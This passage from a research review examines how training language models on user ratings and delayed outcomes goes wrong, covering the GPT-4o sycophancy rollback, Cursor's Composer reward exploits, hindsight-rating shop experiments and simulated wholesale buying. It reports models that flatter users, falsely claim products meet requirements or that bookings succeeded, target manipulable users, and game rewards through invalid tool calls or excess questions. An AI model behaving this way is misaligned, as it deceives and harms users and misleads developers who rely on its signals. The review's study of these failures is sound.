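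Han and colleagues found this failure by reading the conversations, which made it immediately clear that the model was ending them too early, so delay had little to do with it. They limited the problem by choosing a smaller weight. They also suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer is sufficiently helpful, so that a model cannot sacrifice helpfulness for hearts.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

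On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, then withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give ChatGPT's answers. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

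OpenAI published two explanations that differ in emphasis. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, written just after the rollback, says that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily in future. In the later post, OpenAI says that thumbs-up data can favour agreeable answers, but attributes more of the problem to a combination of changes, including changes to memory and data freshness. According to that post, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

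OpenAI has not published the weights, but invented numbers show how changes can pass separately and fail together. Suppose the main reward favours a candid answer over a flattering one by 0.1, and each of three new signals favours the flattering one by 0.2. If a single new signal gets 15% of the total weight, the candid answer still wins by 0.85 × 0.1 − 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.055. If all three get 15%, the flattering answer wins by 0.45 × 0.2 − 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.035. (The actual interaction must have been more complicated, since the changes to memory and data were not reward signals.)

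Before the release, OpenAI's tests on stored data looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly report sycophancy, and several were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI was researching related behaviour, but its release process included no test for sycophancy. The company gave the favourable results more weight than its testers' vague unease and released the model.

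Many users complained immediately. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model gets with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Short-term feedback does not fully explain the problem, because OpenAI could see the flattery within three days of release, and its testers had sensed something wrong before that. A thumbs-up records whether someone liked an answer, and people can like unearned praise however long a company waits. It is also unclear whether the A/B test misjudged what most users wanted, because the people who complained were not a random sample. The test results and the complaints may have differed because a person in a small test who is told their idea is brilliant cannot know that everyone else is told the same.

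OpenAI then said it would treat problems with hallucination, deception or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence is only qualitative. It added tests for sycophancy, promised to give its expert testers' impressions more weight, and planned an optional early-testing phase for some updates. These changes add checks on the finished model but do not change what a thumbs-up measures.

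### Return visits and the decision to release

The sycophancy posts mention that OpenAI looks at "usage patterns" in A/B tests. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, gives more detail. It reports that the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure by April 2025. OpenAI had tested several candidates for the update, and a version known internally as HH stood out. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH did too much to keep conversations going and validate the user, but OpenAI gave more weight to the metrics.

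OpenAI's spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, replied that the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". This is a reasonable use of retention, but the tone team objected that HH drew people back partly by flattering them, and a count of return visits doesn't show why people returned. There is also reason to doubt the remedy in OpenAI's first post, because return visits were the slower measure that OpenAI already had, and they agreed with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

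The problem continued after the rollback, which restored a March version called GG. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described the last couple of updates, including GG, as too sycophantic, but OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding. In August, OpenAI made GPT-5, a less validating model, the default. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. Reporting of this kind cannot establish how many of these crises would have happened anyway. But some of these people had used ChatGPT for hours every day, which would have counted as success under a measure of daily return visits.

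The episode involved two kinds of harm. Many users noticed the flattery, which was visible in a single answer. Dependence or delusions took weeks to develop, and the people affected were in a poor position to report them. Altman had received odd emails from such users in March, but OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. That lack of monitoring explains some of why the company was slow to recognize dependence and delusions, but the time they took to develop plausibly explains much of it.

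The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), suggests that OpenAI relied on user reactions well beyond thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed users a pair of answers and asked which they preferred. People involved in the training called training on these choices "local user preference optimization". It contributed a great deal to GPT-4o's popularity but did little to improve its results on internal tests of science or reasoning. Engineers kept using the signals in later updates, despite warnings from some staff that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

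Asking users to choose between two answers would have helped Meta with its model's goodbyes, because both answers follow the same conversation. It doesn't protect against sycophancy, because a person who sees a candid answer beside a flattering one can sincerely prefer the flattering one, and their choice will accurately reflect that preference.

When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose the model every day, which Fortune (2026) put at about 100,000 people. One wrote that only GPT-4o had made them feel loved. These users had had plenty of time to compare it with newer models, so it would be hasty to conclude that they were exploited. Some might well stand by their choice in hindsight, but daily use doesn't show which ones.

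### Cursor's live training

Programmers give a different sort of reaction because they have to act on the answer. Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab feature suggests the next edit as the user types. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe training Tab, which handles more than 400 million requests a day, on which suggestions people accept or reject. Jain reports that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If that 28% is a relative increase, people accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and saw fewer unwanted ones.

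Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains the procedure, which AI Beat covered in March 2026 in *The agent learns to dodge*. Cursor collects billions of tokens (units of text) from users' work with the current model, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model and checks it on a set of coding tests. If the model has not got worse, Cursor releases it and starts again. One cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the training data close to the behaviour of the model being trained. This reduces the risk of reinforcing a habit past the point where it helps.

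In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The model also responded 10.3% faster, so some of the drop in dissatisfied messages may be due to shorter waits. At Chai, adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error and don't say how long an edit had to stay in the code to count. Persistence is still a more demanding test than a thumbs-up, because programmers usually remove edits they find don't work, but it doesn't detect problems they miss, such as an unnoticed security flaw.

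The post describes two exploits. One involved tool calls, the instructions Composer issues to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Training then increased the number of invalid calls on difficult tasks, where Composer was likely to fail. If the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, an attempt with a 30% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, while a discarded example has an effective reward of 0. Training made ordinary attempts at such tasks less likely but didn't discourage invalid calls, so invalid calls replaced them. Cursor fixed this by counting examples with invalid calls as failures.

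The other exploit was harder to correct. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, so it faced no penalty for code it did not write. It began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and it edited much less often. Asking is the right response to an ambiguous request, so treating every question as a failure would not have worked. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward, but did not specify how in the post.

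Jackson and colleagues argue that live training gives a model more incentive to exploit its reward but also makes exploits harder to get away with, because real users have work to do and will object. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, then raising it "by definition, leads to a better model". That is true, but the difficulty is in making the reward capture what users want. In the second case, users presumably found the extra questions annoying, yet asking them kept earning a higher reward until engineers intervened. Their stronger argument is that frequent releases and close monitoring let a company find such faults quickly. This works for exploits that show up in a daily chart, for example as a falling edit rate.

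Cursor also uses rewards that don't come from live user reactions. It trained Composer 2.5 with 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one kind of task, the model must rebuild a deleted feature, and automated tests check the result. Cursor found unexpected exploits in the synthetic tasks too, so using rewards that don't depend on user reactions does not remove the problem.

Users currently respond to most of Composer's edits within an hour. Cursor expects future agents to work unattended for several hours at a time, so users will respond less often but will judge a complete piece of work. The company considers such feedback more accurate and is adapting its training to the longer wait for it.

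### What developers say they optimize for

Companies describe the aims of their products more readily than the rewards they use in training. Cursor's 2026 account is the most specific of those discussed here. In it, Cursor names the three results it measured in its A/B test and says that some of the reward comes from edits, but does not give the full formula.

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement" and says it wants to help users "thrive and reach their goals". Its second sycophancy post lists considerations that go into the reward, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them, but does not give their weights. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5%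 before the end of the year.

In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google and asked staff for "better use of user signals". Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, interprets this as a decision to pursue engagement even if that makes OpenAI's models more sycophantic. The quoted words don't establish that, because a company could also make better use of user signals by correcting for flattery. But Altman also wanted OpenAI at the top of leaderboards such as LM Arena, which ranks models by which of two answers users prefer. A model can rise in that ranking by being more agreeable as well as more useful. By early 2026, however, OpenAI had added guardrails to its newer models that discourage the kind of relationships people had formed with GPT-4o, according to Fortune.

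Han and colleagues at Meta write that they do not claim to optimize users' actual satisfaction and that hearts are a practical proxy for it. They would like to train on retention or trust in future, but they warn that retention is much harder to model because it takes so long to observe and may have little connection to any particular answer.

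## Experiments that compare immediate approval with later results

A heart on a chatbot's message shows that someone liked it, but not what happened after they followed its advice. Some researchers therefore run experiments that record both the immediate reaction and the later result. Most of these experiments use simulated users, because a computer can generate the later result immediately.

### Ratings that depend on what the chatbot said

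The quality of a chatbot's advice about which television to buy depends on how good the television turns out to be. Someone who rates the advice at the end of the conversation has to predict this, partly from what the chatbot has just told them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that training on such ratings rewards a model for making people too optimistic.

They separate the conversation, which ends at time k, from the N steps after it, in which the user acts and the results arrive. The user's utility is the discounted sum of the rewards in those later steps:

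U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ), summed from t = k to t = k + N

Here sₜ is the state of the world, aₜ is what the user does, and r depends on the user's preferences. Foresight value and hindsight value are both expectations of U, but they draw the state of the world at time k from different places:

foresight value = E[U], with sₖ drawn from the user's beliefs after the conversation

hindsight value = E[U], with sₖ drawn from a simulator that has not seen the conversation

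What the chatbot said affects what the user does next in both cases, but it affects the predicted results of those actions only in foresight value.

Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to a customer, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0, and that one model has a 30% chance of being suitable. Buying it is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so a customer who knows the odds buys nothing and gets 0. If the chatbot convinces the customer that the chance is 90%, the foresight value of buying is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the customer buys. The hindsight value is still −0.4. The false claim therefore gets a higher rating than the truth when customers rate immediately, but a lower one when they rate in hindsight.

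Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate simulator need not encourage deception, because nothing the chatbot says can change the simulator's errors. But those errors can still increase the chatbot's reward. If the simulator estimated the chance at 60%, the purchase would have a value of 0.2, and training would then favour whatever persuades customers to buy, including the same false claim.

The researchers also prove a limit on what raters miss by looking only N steps ahead. If the reward at each step can vary by at most D, the estimated difference in utility between two chatbots is off by at most

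γᴺ⁺¹ · D/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and D = 1, the largest possible difference is 10. A rating can be off by as much as 9 if given immediately, 0.38 if given after 30 steps, and less than 0.02 after 60. The result assumes that raters see everything that happens before they answer, so it doesn't apply to consequences that stay hidden.

### Shop assistants trained on two kinds of rating

Liang and colleagues tested the argument in a simulated shop. The chatbot knows the prices and eight features of three products. The customer does not know the features, and sometimes does not know the prices, but has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution. After the conversation, the customer buys one of the products or nothing. Utility is 0 for no purchase and −1 for a product that does not meet the requirement. For a product that meets it, utility is the lowest price of any such product divided by the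 price paid.

In one conversation from the study, two televisions with 8K resolution cost $1,438 and $1,860. A third cost $1,010, but its listing did not give a resolution. Buying the cheaper 8K set has a utility of 1, and buying the more expensive one has a utility of 1,438/1,860 = 0.77. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that the $1,010 set also had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 set.

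The chatbots were two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. The customer visited two shops, decided what to buy in each, and said which shop's service it preferred. For hindsight training, before stating a preference, it learned whether each product it had bought met its requirement. The researchers call this partial hindsight because the customer learns nothing about the products it didn't buy. They collected 10,000 comparisons with hindsight and 10,000 without. They trained the chatbots on these comparisons with direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Kuaishou adapted for survey answers, and with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a reward model.

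With immediate ratings, the customers' satisfaction rose steadily during training while their utility fell. With hindsight, both rose. The table gives the final averages for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings, DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Immediate ratings, PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight, DPO | 0.35 | 0.18 |
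| Partial hindsight, PPO | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Since only an unsuitable purchase has negative utility, an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that did not meet their requirement. Almost all customers were delighted with the service. They were supposed to give the lowest score for misleading information and the highest for accurate information, but they could not check which they had received.

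Hindsight training also worked, though slightly less well, when the chatbot's own small model simulated the outcomes, with a utility of 0.12 under PPO. The researchers found the same divergence in tasks about choosing restaurants and online courses. Training on immediate ratings in the shop task also made Llama-3-8B worse at detecting false answers to general questions. Its accuracy on a yes-or-no test fell from 57% to 50%, the level of guessing, but was 58% after hindsight training.

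These results depend on how well a language model simulates a customer. To check this, Liang and colleagues showed ten of the training scenarios to 30 people each. The simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten. This is encouraging but compatible with a true rate of agreement as low as about 74%. The shop setting is also unusually favourable to deception, because only the chatbot knows the facts and it can win the customer's approval with a false claim about them.

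### Two hundred shoppers

The researchers then recruited 200 people online. Half talked to a version of Llama-3-8B trained on immediate ratings and half to one trained on partial hindsight, across ten shopping scenarios. Each participant had a requirement for the product, could ask about the relevant feature and the price, and decided whether to buy. They then rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers next learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

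| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (share returning the product) | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they learned the result. An A/B test based on that first rating would have shown no meaningful difference, and might have slightly favoured the chatbot that misled them. After people learned the result, the ratings differed by more than a full point, which is far too large a gap to be due to chance.

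People's first ratings also correlated with their true utility for the chatbot trained on hindsight, but the researchers found no significant correlation for the one trained on first ratings. Training a model to raise the first rating thus seems to have made that rating a poorer proxy for true utility.

Participants didn't spend their own money or choose their own requirement, so their regret was mild and somewhat artificial. They also picked from a few set questions and read answers the chatbots wrote in advance. In an open conversation, they might have caught some of the false claims by asking follow-up questions, or the chatbot might have had more chances to reassure them.

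### Learning whom to mislead

The simulated shoppers were all equally easy to fool, but a model can also learn which users to fool. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. When only 2% of users would reward encouragement of harmful behaviour, the model learned to recognize them from cues about their character and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Cursor's daily charts would be poor protection against this, because a change that affects 2% of users barely moves an average.

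In a booking task, users could not see that the booking tool had failed. The model learned to claim it had made the booking, or to talk users out of the trip. Such behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, although the model had started out almost entirely well behaved. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety data to the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the models' scores on safety tests. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better, but sometimes the trained model still manipulated users in subtler ways. The researchers wrote the rules for how users react, so their results show what training does if such users exist, but not how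 common such users are.

### Models that learn overnight from users' thanks

A deployed model may learn from its users repeatedly, so that each round of training affects the data for the next. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied this process in two very small language models, with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. Each model attempted 30 tasks a day and trained every night on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successful. Most of the 127 runs lasted two weeks, and six lasted a year. Only some runs judged attempts by simulated users' reactions, while others used the true outcome or the model's own judgment.

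The main setting was another simulated shop, where users always knew whether a purchase was right. When the smaller model learned from true outcomes, its test score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When it learned from its own judgments of its work, its score reached 55 in a week but fell to 27 the next. In year-long runs, a model that judged its work after seeing the user's words ended with an average score of 5, compared with 61 for one that learned from true outcomes.

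Kongsilp also built a separate model to score users' reactions, then made the simulated users behave more like real people, who are often polite about failure. One simulated shopper asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. The shopping model bought nothing, and the shopper warmly thanked it for trying. The scoring model gave this reaction the top score with 92% confidence, so the failed attempt became a training example.

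In three of five runs, the model trained on between one and three polite farewells like this on the first night. Those runs scored between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered, while the other two reached 55 and 57. The model bought something in 19% of its tests before any training, but in only 4% after a collapse. The runs failed because the judge mistook the shopper's courtesy for approval. Delay and ignorance don't explain the failure, since the shopper knew immediately that there were no loafers.

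An improved reading model first checked whether a reaction clearly judged the result. On recorded reactions, it misread 1.0% of farewells and polite complaints as success, compared with 15.8% for its predecessor. The test was not fully independent, because the instructions for labelling the model's training data included an example almost identical to the loafers reply. Four of the five new runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks. Their scores then fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at least 90% of what they learned from was truly successful. Kongsilp does not know why they fell. These runs had only about two lessons a day, a tenth as many as the runs that learned from true outcomes, but earlier runs had kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer.

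The other setting was τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which the model changes flight bookings and retail orders in a database that the simulated customer cannot see. Here 80% of the conversations that became lessons were failures. The reading model had correctly interpreted the customers, who were sincerely grateful because they believed the agent had done what they asked.

Rare success makes this problem worse. In conversations recorded before training, the reading model detected approval after 50% of successful retail tasks and only 6% of failed ones, so customers' reactions were quite informative. But the larger model completed only 11% of retail tasks in its first test. At these rates, the share of failures among its lessons would be

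0.89 × 0.06/(0.89 × 0.06 + 0.11 × 0.50) = 49%

If training on those lessons lowers the success rate to 3%, the model's final rate, the share of failures among the lessons rises to 80%. The lessons therefore get worse as the model does, even if customers' reactions remain as informative as before. For airline tasks, the reactions were misleading from the start, since customers expressed approval after 30% of failures but only 6% of successes.

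When the larger model learned from customers' reactions for 30 days, the share of all test tasks it completed fell from 23% to 4%. The share also fell, to 13%, in runs that learned only from real successes, so learning from failed attempts cannot explain the whole decline. Most of those successes were in airline tasks, and the model may have lost skills it practised less. The difference was clearest in the airline tests, where models that learned from true outcomes completed 35% of tasks and models that learned from customers' reactions completed 2%. Each of these figures is an average of only three runs.

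Across 97 two-week runs in the shop, the share of failures among a run's lessons had a rank correlation of −0.81 with its final score. Kongsilp acknowledges that this correlation is partly circular, because a collapsed model can produce only failures. Without the runs that learned from true outcomes, the correlation was −0.61. The first night is a better test because every run began with about the same skill. Of 20 runs that relied on a reading model, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, 12 ended at 28 or above, and the remaining run never learned from anything.

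### Evidence from students and Claude users

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey who were practising mathematics. Some used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some used a version with safeguards that gave hints instead of answers, and the rest used neither. Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those with neither, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without help. The version with safeguards improved practice performance by 127% and largely avoided the drop in exam performance.

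The harm appeared within a single session, when the students took the exam. Practice scores did not reveal it because a correct answer counts the same whether the student or the chatbot worked it out. Students who had used the ordinary chatbot also did not think they had learned less, so a developer who trained a tutor on either practice scores or students' impressions would have had no warning. Practice scores wrongly ranked the ordinary chatbot above no chatbot, but they also ranked the safeguarded tutor above the ordinary one, so a developer using them to choose between the two would have picked the better one in this case.

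Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied what people approve of in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They call a conversation disempowering if it leaves someone with false beliefs, value judgements that are not really their own, or actions that do not fit their values. Because a person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Examples include a chatbot that confirms a user's belief in a conspiracy, declares a partner "toxic", or scripts every message the user sends to a love interest.

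Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% (about one in 1,300) of 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowering potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

The researchers studied approval in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. The pattern held across subject areas, so a tendency to rate personal conversations more highly than technical ones does not fully explain it.

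When the transcript contained signs that the harm had already happened, approval depended on the kind of harm. It was well below average when users had taken actions or adopted judgements that did not fit their values. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But approval was still above average when users had adopted false beliefs. Some of these users had ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions because of those beliefs, and most showed no regret.

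The researchers compared different conversations rather than the same people's ratings at two times, so the comparison doesn't show that people approved before acting and regretted it afterwards. They also identified harmful actions partly by looking for expressions of regret, and people who express regret are likely to give poor ratings. The result for false beliefs is more informative because nothing in its definition favours a high rating. It suggests that acting on bad advice doesn't correct a person's rating if they never find out the advice was bad.

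Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, sampled up to 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers barely changed how often the chosen answer was disempowering. This is a better result than users' thumbs-up ratings would suggest, but it means that training on this reward would do little to remove such answers.

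### Delay and invisibility

A rating can miss a bad result because the result has not arrived yet or because the rater cannot see it. Williams and colleagues list these as separate causes of unreliable feedback, and waiting helps only with delay. Suppose users eventually notice a share v of failures, after an average of τ days. If they notice them at a constant rate, the share they have noticed by day t is

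v(1 − e^(−t/τ))

Now suppose half of a model's answers are failures and users approve of everything except failures they have noticed. Immediately after the answer, half of the approvals are for failures. If users eventually notice 90% of failures, after ten days on average, only 13% of approvals are for failures by day 30. If they notice only 20%, but within a day on average, the share is 44% on day 30 and stays there however long the developer waits.

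Liang and colleagues study people's mistaken predictions about the future. They distinguish this from earlier theoretical work on raters who cannot see everything an AI does. The two problems overlap in their shop experiment, where customers predict badly only because they cannot see the products' features. The study is strong evidence that knowing the result improves ratings. But its human participants typically finished the whole study in under five minutes, so it does not test what happens when the result takes weeks. By then, people may have forgotten the advice, or other things may have affected the result.

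Even with hindsight, customers in the simulated shop did not learn some facts. One customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $770 and $950, but the chatbot trained on partial hindsight said the $950 one was the only choice. The customer bought it and found that it met the requirement. The utility was 770/950 = 0.81 instead of 1, and no later rating could reflect the loss, because the customer never learned about the cheaper machine. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that partial hindsight may still encourage a chatbot to conceal prices.

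Users could see GPT-4o's flattery in a single answer, and the result was also plain in the case of the polite shopper without loafers. The problem in these cases was what people rewarded or how the system interpreted their reaction, not a delayed or hidden outcome.

Whether a failure counts as delayed or invisible can depend on when the experiment ends. Kongsilp's simulated customers disappear after the conversation, but a real customer whose flight the agent had failed to cancel would probably find out from a card statement or an airline's reminder. Kongsilp therefore suggests learning from what people do later, such as returning a product, repeating a request or cancelling a booking, which politeness does not distort. This would reveal some of the failures that customers had thanked the agent for, though only after a longer wait. It would not reveal a refund that the agent gave against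 company policy, because the customer would have no reason to complain.

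## Training language models on outcomes that take weeks

Cursor can update its coding model several times a day because its users react quickly. A developer who waited 90 days for the result of each update could make about four updates a year, and might replace the model before learning much from them. Researchers have avoided the wait by simulating a business quarter or the rest of a conversation, and by using events that have already happened. Others argue against training models on distant rewards, because a longer horizon gives a model more ways to exploit the reward.

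### Ninety days at a wholesaler

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026), a preprint from the company Oro AI, tests language models as buyers for a simulated produce wholesaler. Each run of the simulator, SMB Bench, covers 90 days. Every morning the model starts a new conversation, with its own notebook to remind it of earlier days. It can search the business's records, compare suppliers' prices and order perishable goods, which the business sells to walk-in shoppers and to six restaurants and caterers.

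Some effects of these orders are easy to miss. When a shelf is empty, the business has no record of the sales it loses. Customers who receive short deliveries order less in later weeks, and after three weeks of 10% shortfalls the business loses two-thirds of their orders. The model can protect these customers with "cover", which automatically buys missing goods locally at about 2.5 times the wholesale price. But cover uses cash that the business needs for its next orders.

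The simulator has six businesses, each with three versions of the quarter. In one version, customers tolerate short deliveries. In another they react to them, and in the third they react and the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable from day 21. All three look identical on the first morning. Bansal and colleagues ran 16 models three times on each of these 18 tasks, and 859 of the 864 runs produced a valid score:

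| Buyer | Average profit per quarter |
|---|---|
| Solver that knows the future | $16,923 |
| Scripted expert | $10,795 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 |
| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 |
| GPT-6 Luna (lowest of the 16 models) | −$8,667 |

Only three models beat the fixed rule on average. The rule estimates demand from the previous 14 days and buys from the cheapest supplier.

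The researchers examined the notes and reasoning of nine of the models in 323 quarters with customers who reacted to shortfalls, to find out what the models had understood. In 69 quarters (21.4%), the model wrote that orders were falling because of its own short deliveries. It also extended cover to all six customers within three mornings in only 12 of the quarters (3.7%). These percentages somewhat understate how well models did if they avoided the problem from the start. Gemini 4 Argon, for example, had full cover by day 14, so it had little reason to diagnose shortfalls later. This does not explain Grok 4.7's results, since it recorded the connection in 26 runs and acted promptly in none.

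The models also failed to act on their notes when they didn't need to wait for an outcome. In 107 of the 136 cases where a model wrote down a numerical forecast of demand, it stocked less than 60% of that amount. Some of the poor results therefore came from not acting on a diagnosis, and learning the outcome sooner would not necessarily have helped.

### A daily proxy that lowered profit

Bansal and colleagues had first tried training on an early signal. They scored a model's decisions about restocking onions each morning by comparing the local margin with that of the fixed rule. Training reliably raised this score on the training business, but profit over the full 90 days fell. The preprint does not give the size of either change.

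The daily score left out several costs. Products on the same truck share a minimum-order fee, stock left over today may spoil later, and all purchases draw on the same cash. Early versions ordered so aggressively that the warehouse refused up to 306 cases in a quarter.

This is proxy exploitation, but delay explains only part of it. A refused delivery shows up within days. The score left out such costs mainly because it covered one product. A score for the whole day's buying could have included many of them without waiting until day 90.

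### Practising from saved mornings

The researchers then trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, on end-of-quarter results. They used records of earlier runs by stronger models to restore the simulated business to its exact state on a morning between days 60 and 85. From there, Qwen played the rest of the quarter four times. Each attempt got a reward R of 1 if it finished without an error and made more profit than the original run, and 0 otherwise. Because all the attempts shared the same history and future random events, differences in profit came mostly from Qwen's decisions.

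Training gave each attempt the credit

A = (R − R̄)/R̄

where R̄ is the average reward of the four. If one attempt succeeds, R̄ is 0.25, so the success gets a credit of 3 and each failure gets −1. If all four succeed or all four fail, nobody can tell from the reward which was best, and the credit is zero. That happened for half of the 16 mornings used in training.

Rewarding profit in dollars caused a different problem. An attempt that crashed because of a malformed command counted as a loss of about $65,000. If the other three attempts each did $45,000 better than the crashed one, each got a credit of $15,000 (45,000/3), even if all three were worse than the original run. With dollar rewards, the share of attempts that finished fell from 100% to 69% over four updates, compared with 94% for the one-bit reward, although the two methods also calculated credit differently.

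However, the one-bit reward ignores the size of gains and losses. A strategy that beats the original run by $100 three times and falls $10,000 short once has an average reward of 0.75, but earns an average of $2,425 less per quarter than that run.

On a business held out for the final test, the trained model lost an average of $4,495 per quarter and the untrained model lost $5,984. The gain of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so the 95% interval runs from about −$700 to $3,700. The test would need about 55 quarters per model, instead of 12, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of this size. A simulator can supply that many quarters, but a single real business would take nearly 14 years. The researchers had selected the untrained model when they applied their model-selection rule to a separate validation business.

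The evidence that behaviour changed is clearer. The trained model switched off cover 1.0 times per quarter instead of 5.8, and lost more than $10,000 in one of 12 quarters instead of three. But the researchers had already told both models to turn on cover for every customer on the first morning, a rule they derived from records of the training businesses. So training made Qwen more consistent in following a rule that the researchers had found.

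Better instructions also appear to have helped more than training. On the validation business, better instructions raised the untrained model's average from −$8,599 to $1,216, and training added another $1,203, with a standard error of $2,562. Some of the gain from instructions came from fewer failed runs, each of which counted as a $25,000 loss. The researchers had also refined the instructions on that same business.

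Practising from day 60 or later also shortens the wait for the outcome to between 5 and 30 days. The final score includes an estimate of the orders the business will lose over the next 28 days, so a model cannot raise its score by neglecting customers just before the quarter ends. But the researchers wrote the rules behind all of these effects, so a model can learn from the simulator only about delayed effects that they knew to include.

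### Forecasting events that have already happened

Past events provide real outcomes without a new wait. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. For each question, they chose a random date before betting was due to close and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model stated a probability p, and its reward was

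−(p − y)²

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the event's true probability was q, the expected reward is

−(p − q)² − q(1 − q)

The first term is zero only when p = q, so the model does best by reporting the true probability. The second term is the penalty from chance, which no forecaster can avoid. It averages 0.25 when q is 0.5.

This chance element can make language models overconfident in their forecasts when they are trained with GRPO, a standard method. GRPO samples several answers to a question and divides the differences between their rewards by the rewards' standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening and the model gives two forecasts, 5% and 15%. The lower forecast's reward is 0.02 higher if the event doesn't happen, and the higher forecast's is 0.18 higher if it does. These advantages balance on average, since 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.1 × 0.18.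 But with two answers, dividing by the standard deviation makes both advantages the same size. The lower forecast has the advantage nine times as often, so training pushes the model towards 0%.

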